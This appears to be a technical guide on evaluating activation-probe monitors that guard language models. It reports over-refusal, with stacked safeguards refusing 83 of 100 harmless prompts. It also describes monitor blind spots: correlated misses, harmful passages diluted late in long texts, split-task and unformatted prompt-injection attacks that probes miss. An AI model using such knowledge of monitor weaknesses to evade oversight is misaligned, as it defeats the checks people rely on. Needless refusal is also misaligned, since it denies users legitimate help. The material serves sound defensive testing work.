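Two probes on the same model may not complement each other in this way. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied systems in which every safeguard must let a prompt through for an attack to succeed. If two safeguards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

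$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, 5.5% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they always missed the same attacks.

The study's two probes read different layers of Vicuna-7B but had the same training examples. On the same 800 attack prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30 and the early-layer probe blocked none, so adding the early-layer probe caught no further attacks.

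The early-layer probe seems to have detected topic more than harm. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless prompts with one of 0.866. Even the middle-layer probe, which recognised plain harmful prompts well, separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792. Adding probes like these can widen a monitor's coverage without adding much evidence of harm.

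Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests succeeded. The results for the two probes had a correlation of 0.646, the highest of any pair of safeguards. But two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.620, so the probes may fail on the same requests mostly because some requests are easier for attackers than others. The study therefore does not show that probes on the same model share a special weakness. It used two older seven-billion-parameter models, and each of its probes read one layer, unlike Anthropic's.

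The false alarms also accumulated. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while the unprotected model refused 8. When each safeguard ran alone, only 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The other 23 refusals probably arose because two of the safeguards changed how the model generated its replies. Monitors that only read cannot affect one another in this way.

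A system that refuses whenever any of its monitors raises a flag will have at least as many false alarms as the monitor with the most, even if the monitors only read activations. Correlation between monitors helps here because those that flag the same harmless prompts add fewer new refusals. Cunningham and colleagues kept false alarms from accumulating in their comparison of ensembles by setting a single threshold on each ensemble's combined score, so that each refused 0.1% of ordinary chats.

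## How can a developer find a monitor's blind spots?

A developer can look for blind spots by putting the same harmful passage in different places in a text and checking where the monitor misses it. For each passage, the developer makes three test texts, with the passage in the first, middle or last third of otherwise harmless material. The developer then runs the monitor on them at its normal threshold and reports a separate miss rate for each position. Repeating the test at several text lengths, up to the longest the monitor will process in use, shows the length at which dilution begins.

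A single miss rate across all texts can hide a blind spot. A monitor that misses 2% of early passages, 2% of middle ones and 26% of late ones has an average miss rate of 10%, the same as a monitor that misses 10% everywhere.

Existing studies differ on where in a text language models handle harmful content worst. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) moved harmful sentences around in texts of 1,500 tokens and found that Llama 3 detected them best at the beginning and worst at the end. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) moved fragments of a harmful task among four regions of a long text and found that the models' safety hardly changed. Both studies tested how language models respond to prompts, not how probes score them, so a developer has to test the monitor itself.

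For an agent that works in many steps, the place of the evidence also determines when a flag is useful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. They divide the detection rate into flags before, inside and after the window:

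$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful}) = \rho_{\text{early}} + \rho_{\text{timely}} + \rho_{\text{late}}$$

A flag counts as a success only if it comes in time. The tested monitors read text, not activations. The better ones had an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, but every monitor was poor at flagging these attacks in time.

### Probing where the monitor does not read

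The placement test shows where a monitor fails but not why. The developer can then train diagnostic probes at many tokens and layers, using the same labelled examples. If, at the same false positive rate, one of these probes detects cases that the deployed monitor misses, the monitor has a blind spot.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) includes such a map, showing how well a probe could separate permitted from prohibited actions at every layer and at five places along the prompt, or 325 positions for its Qwen model. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the signal could be much weaker nine-tenths of the way through the prompt than at the last token. With hundreds of positions, some will look good by chance, so the developer should confirm the best ones on new examples.

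Fitting a new probe at each position is important. *ForeSight* (2026) trained a classifier on the first token of a model's response and applied it unchanged to later tokens. The classifier remained useful in both models tested, but its accuracy declined in Qwen3-8B. That decline could mean that the evidence had faded or only that its encoding had changed.

The developer should also try a more powerful probe at the token position the monitor already reads. When Doda made the last-token probes 16 times as wide, detection of jailbreaks rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. A larger probe was therefore not a reliable substitute for reading other tokens.

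Harmless texts can also score high at unread tokens, as the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in Doda's tests did, so high scores there are not enough to establish a blind spot.

Developers should repeat the placement test and the map after every model update, since further training can make a probe stale.

### A harmless twin for each harmful case

A monitor that flagged every long document would have a miss rate of zero wherever the harmful passage appeared. To detect this, each harmful test text needs a harmless version with the same surrounding material and a harmless passage of similar length in place of the harmful one. The developer then reports both the miss rate and how often the monitor flags the harmless versions.

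*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how misleading a test without twins can be. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The usual test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same runs. Kale and Vishwanath could separate these moments with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using seven numbers that describe the conversation, such as its length and the number of steps so far. A probe could therefore pass the test without detecting the injection.

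They then compared each attack with several cases at the same moment of the same task, including a clean twin with no injection and a look-alike with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples. The table gives the median share of cases, across six models, that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

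| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its usual formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes seemed to have almost no blind spots because they flagged nearly everything at those moments. The new probes raised far fewer false alarms, but in new applications they also missed many more of the unformatted attacks. The training data needed both kinds of harmless example. When only clean twins were added, the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes in familiar applications, and when only look-alikes were added, they still flagged 37% of clean twins.

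Twins can also show that a probe responds to the form of an attack instead of its meaning. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious banners in screenshots of web pages. It reached an AUROC of 0.998, but they could not show that it scored malicious banners higher than gibberish banners with the same size, position and font. They had only 20 test runs, so a moderate difference may still exist.

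A developer needs to test a monitor on pairs of similar requests about the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate. Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 such pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*. Probes for five models had AUROCs above 0.99 on ordinary test data but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in this set but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. They had flagged at most 1.2% of the prompts in a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

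Schwarz trained a classifier on the twins using only weighted word counts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.955, so the harmful and legitimate requests still differed in vocabulary. A developer can check for this flaw by running a text-only classifier on the twins. Schwarz also kept both members of each pair together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so that no probe was trained on one and tested on the other.

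Both members of a pair may share the quirks of the dataset they came from, so some test material should come from sources outside the training data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested its malicious-request probes only on benchmarks left out of training. Its method adds a short classification question after the user's message, and questions tailored to one benchmark worked less well on other kinds of text. Kale and Vishwanath's new applications served the same purpose.

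### Counting the cases that caused harm

Many attacks fail whether or not a monitor notices them. In Kale and Vishwanath's tests with their main type of injection, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs. A miss rate for all attacks would therefore mostly describe failed ones, so they also reported how many of the successful attacks the probe flagged. In new applications, the probes trained with twins missed many attacks, but for four of the six models, the agent had carried out the attacker's task in far fewer of the missed attacks than of the detected ones.

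To measure detection this way, the developer has to let the model finish its response in a closed test environment while the monitor records its scores but blocks nothing. The test also needs more attempts, since collecting 300 successful attacks at success rates of 9% to 30% takes 1,000 to about 3,300 runs.

Pramod and colleagues used a related control. For most harmful transcripts in which a user had split up a harmful task, they made three versions that each matched the original up to a different point, where the agent refused. In one version, the agent refuses before doing anything harmful, so a monitor that flags it is reacting to the request rather than the agent's actions. The other two can already contain harmful steps by the agent, so flagging them may be justified. In their prompt-injection test, the harmless transcripts also contained an injection, but the agent ignored it. Monitors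 that judged the content of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while those that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99.

Restricting the test to harmful outputs also lets a developer study the cases where an activation monitor would be most useful. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) selected 508 harmful responses that followed written reasoning that looked safe. A monitor of the written reasoning would probably miss these responses. At a false positive rate of 5%, an ordinary probe caught 38.4% of them, and a classifier that followed the probe's scores over time caught 42.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

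Errors in the evaluation code can undermine all of these tests. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, also calculated detection rates for harmful outputs only, but added a note in November that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's experimental results unsupported. A simple safeguard is to run the code on a few made-up cases with known answers.

### Comparing individual verdicts

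Two runs of a monitor can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many cases. Suppose that, out of $n$ cases, $b$ change from right to wrong between the runs and $c$ change from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{|b-c|}{n}, \qquad \text{verdicts changed} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

If 30 cases out of 1,000 change in each direction, accuracy stays the same although 6% of the verdicts are different.

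In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured this effect by varying how many texts the computer processes together and how precisely it stores numbers. Both affect rounding, but neither should matter. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models to classify film reviews and spam, and found that the change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. The share of verdicts that changed was 0.076% at the last token of the prompt and 2.76% at the twentieth token of the response, where accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points.

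The probes themselves were stable, but rounding sometimes changed which word the model wrote next, and the two runs then continued with different text. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the texts had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they matched. A developer who tests a monitor on responses should therefore save each response and score the same text every time. Khatri expects safety monitors to be less stable than these probes, because they are used on harder cases and have to operate at low false positive rates.

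The same count is useful after a model update, because the monitor may miss different cases even if its miss rate stays at 5%. The new misses could all be on one subject or in one part of the text.

### How much can a sample establish?

A monitor that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is $p$, the probability of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

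$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 trials without a miss are enough to support an upper confidence limit of 1% on the miss rate, but a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. With three misses in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

Each place in the text needs its own sample. If the developer divides 300 trials equally among early, middle and late passages and finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3% for each place. Testing the same 300 passages in all three places, again with no misses, lowers each limit to 1% and makes the places easier to compare. But the 900 texts are not 900 independent trials, since a passage that is hard to detect in one place is likely to be hard to detect in another.

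Test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, which causes a similar problem. If each template has $m$ variations and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 300 trials give about as much information as 158 independent trials. If the monitor misses nothing in those 300 trials, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

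Red-teaming reduces the number of independent trials even further. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by a tester who learns from each one as one trial, because the attempts depend on one another. A second trial requires starting over with a different tester or random seed.

Kaur also recommends a positive control, which here could be a monitor with a known blind spot. Suppose the procedure reports a problem in 90% of monitors that have a blind spot and in 10% of those that don't. A clean result then divides the odds of a blind spot by nine. If the second rate were 85%, a clean result would divide the odds by only 1.5.

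These limits apply only to the kinds of case in the test. A test on three hundred English requests for help with cyberattacks gives no limit on the miss rate for requests in another language or about another subject. Similarly, a test on recorded attacks gives no limit on the miss rate for an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

### Comparing selective and dense monitors fairly

A fair comparison of a selective and a dense monitor uses the same language model and training examples, and changes only which positions the monitors read and how they pool them. Otherwise, a difference in performance could have another cause. For example, Kale and Vishwanath's probe caught 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications, compared with 79% for the standard probe, but the two differed in both training data and fitting method. The new fitting method caught 91% with the old data, so the new data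 accounted for only a small part of the gain.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* changed one design choice at a time and compared the versions on the same resampled examples. Replacing the last token with a maximum over all tokens lowered the average AUROC by 0.067, while reading the attention output instead of the residual stream made no clear difference. Such a comparison can still favour the original design if the remaining settings suit it, so each monitor should get equal tuning. Each also needs several training runs. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on additional datasets, choosing the best run instead of the median one raised AUROC by 0.011 on average. A gap that small between monitors could easily come from chance in training, unlike the 0.109 gap between their attention and linear probes.

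Monitors being compared need the same false positive rate on the same harmless texts, including long ones if the monitors will read long texts. The texts a developer uses to set the thresholds can also change which monitor does better. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary material. When that material came from the training applications, their probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications and the standard probe caught 80%. When it came from the new application itself, the standard probe did better, with 87% against 74%.

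In a live test, the attackers need the same information about the design of both monitors, the same feedback after each attempt, and the same time, computing budget and number of queries for each. They should also develop attacks separately for each monitor, because attacks adapted to one would make the other look stronger if replayed against it.

Several independent teams have to test each monitor, because each team's whole campaign counts as one trial. If ten teams attack each monitor, and eight evade the selective one while five evade the dense one, that is weak evidence that the selective monitor is easier to evade, because a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 17% of the time if the monitors were equally robust.
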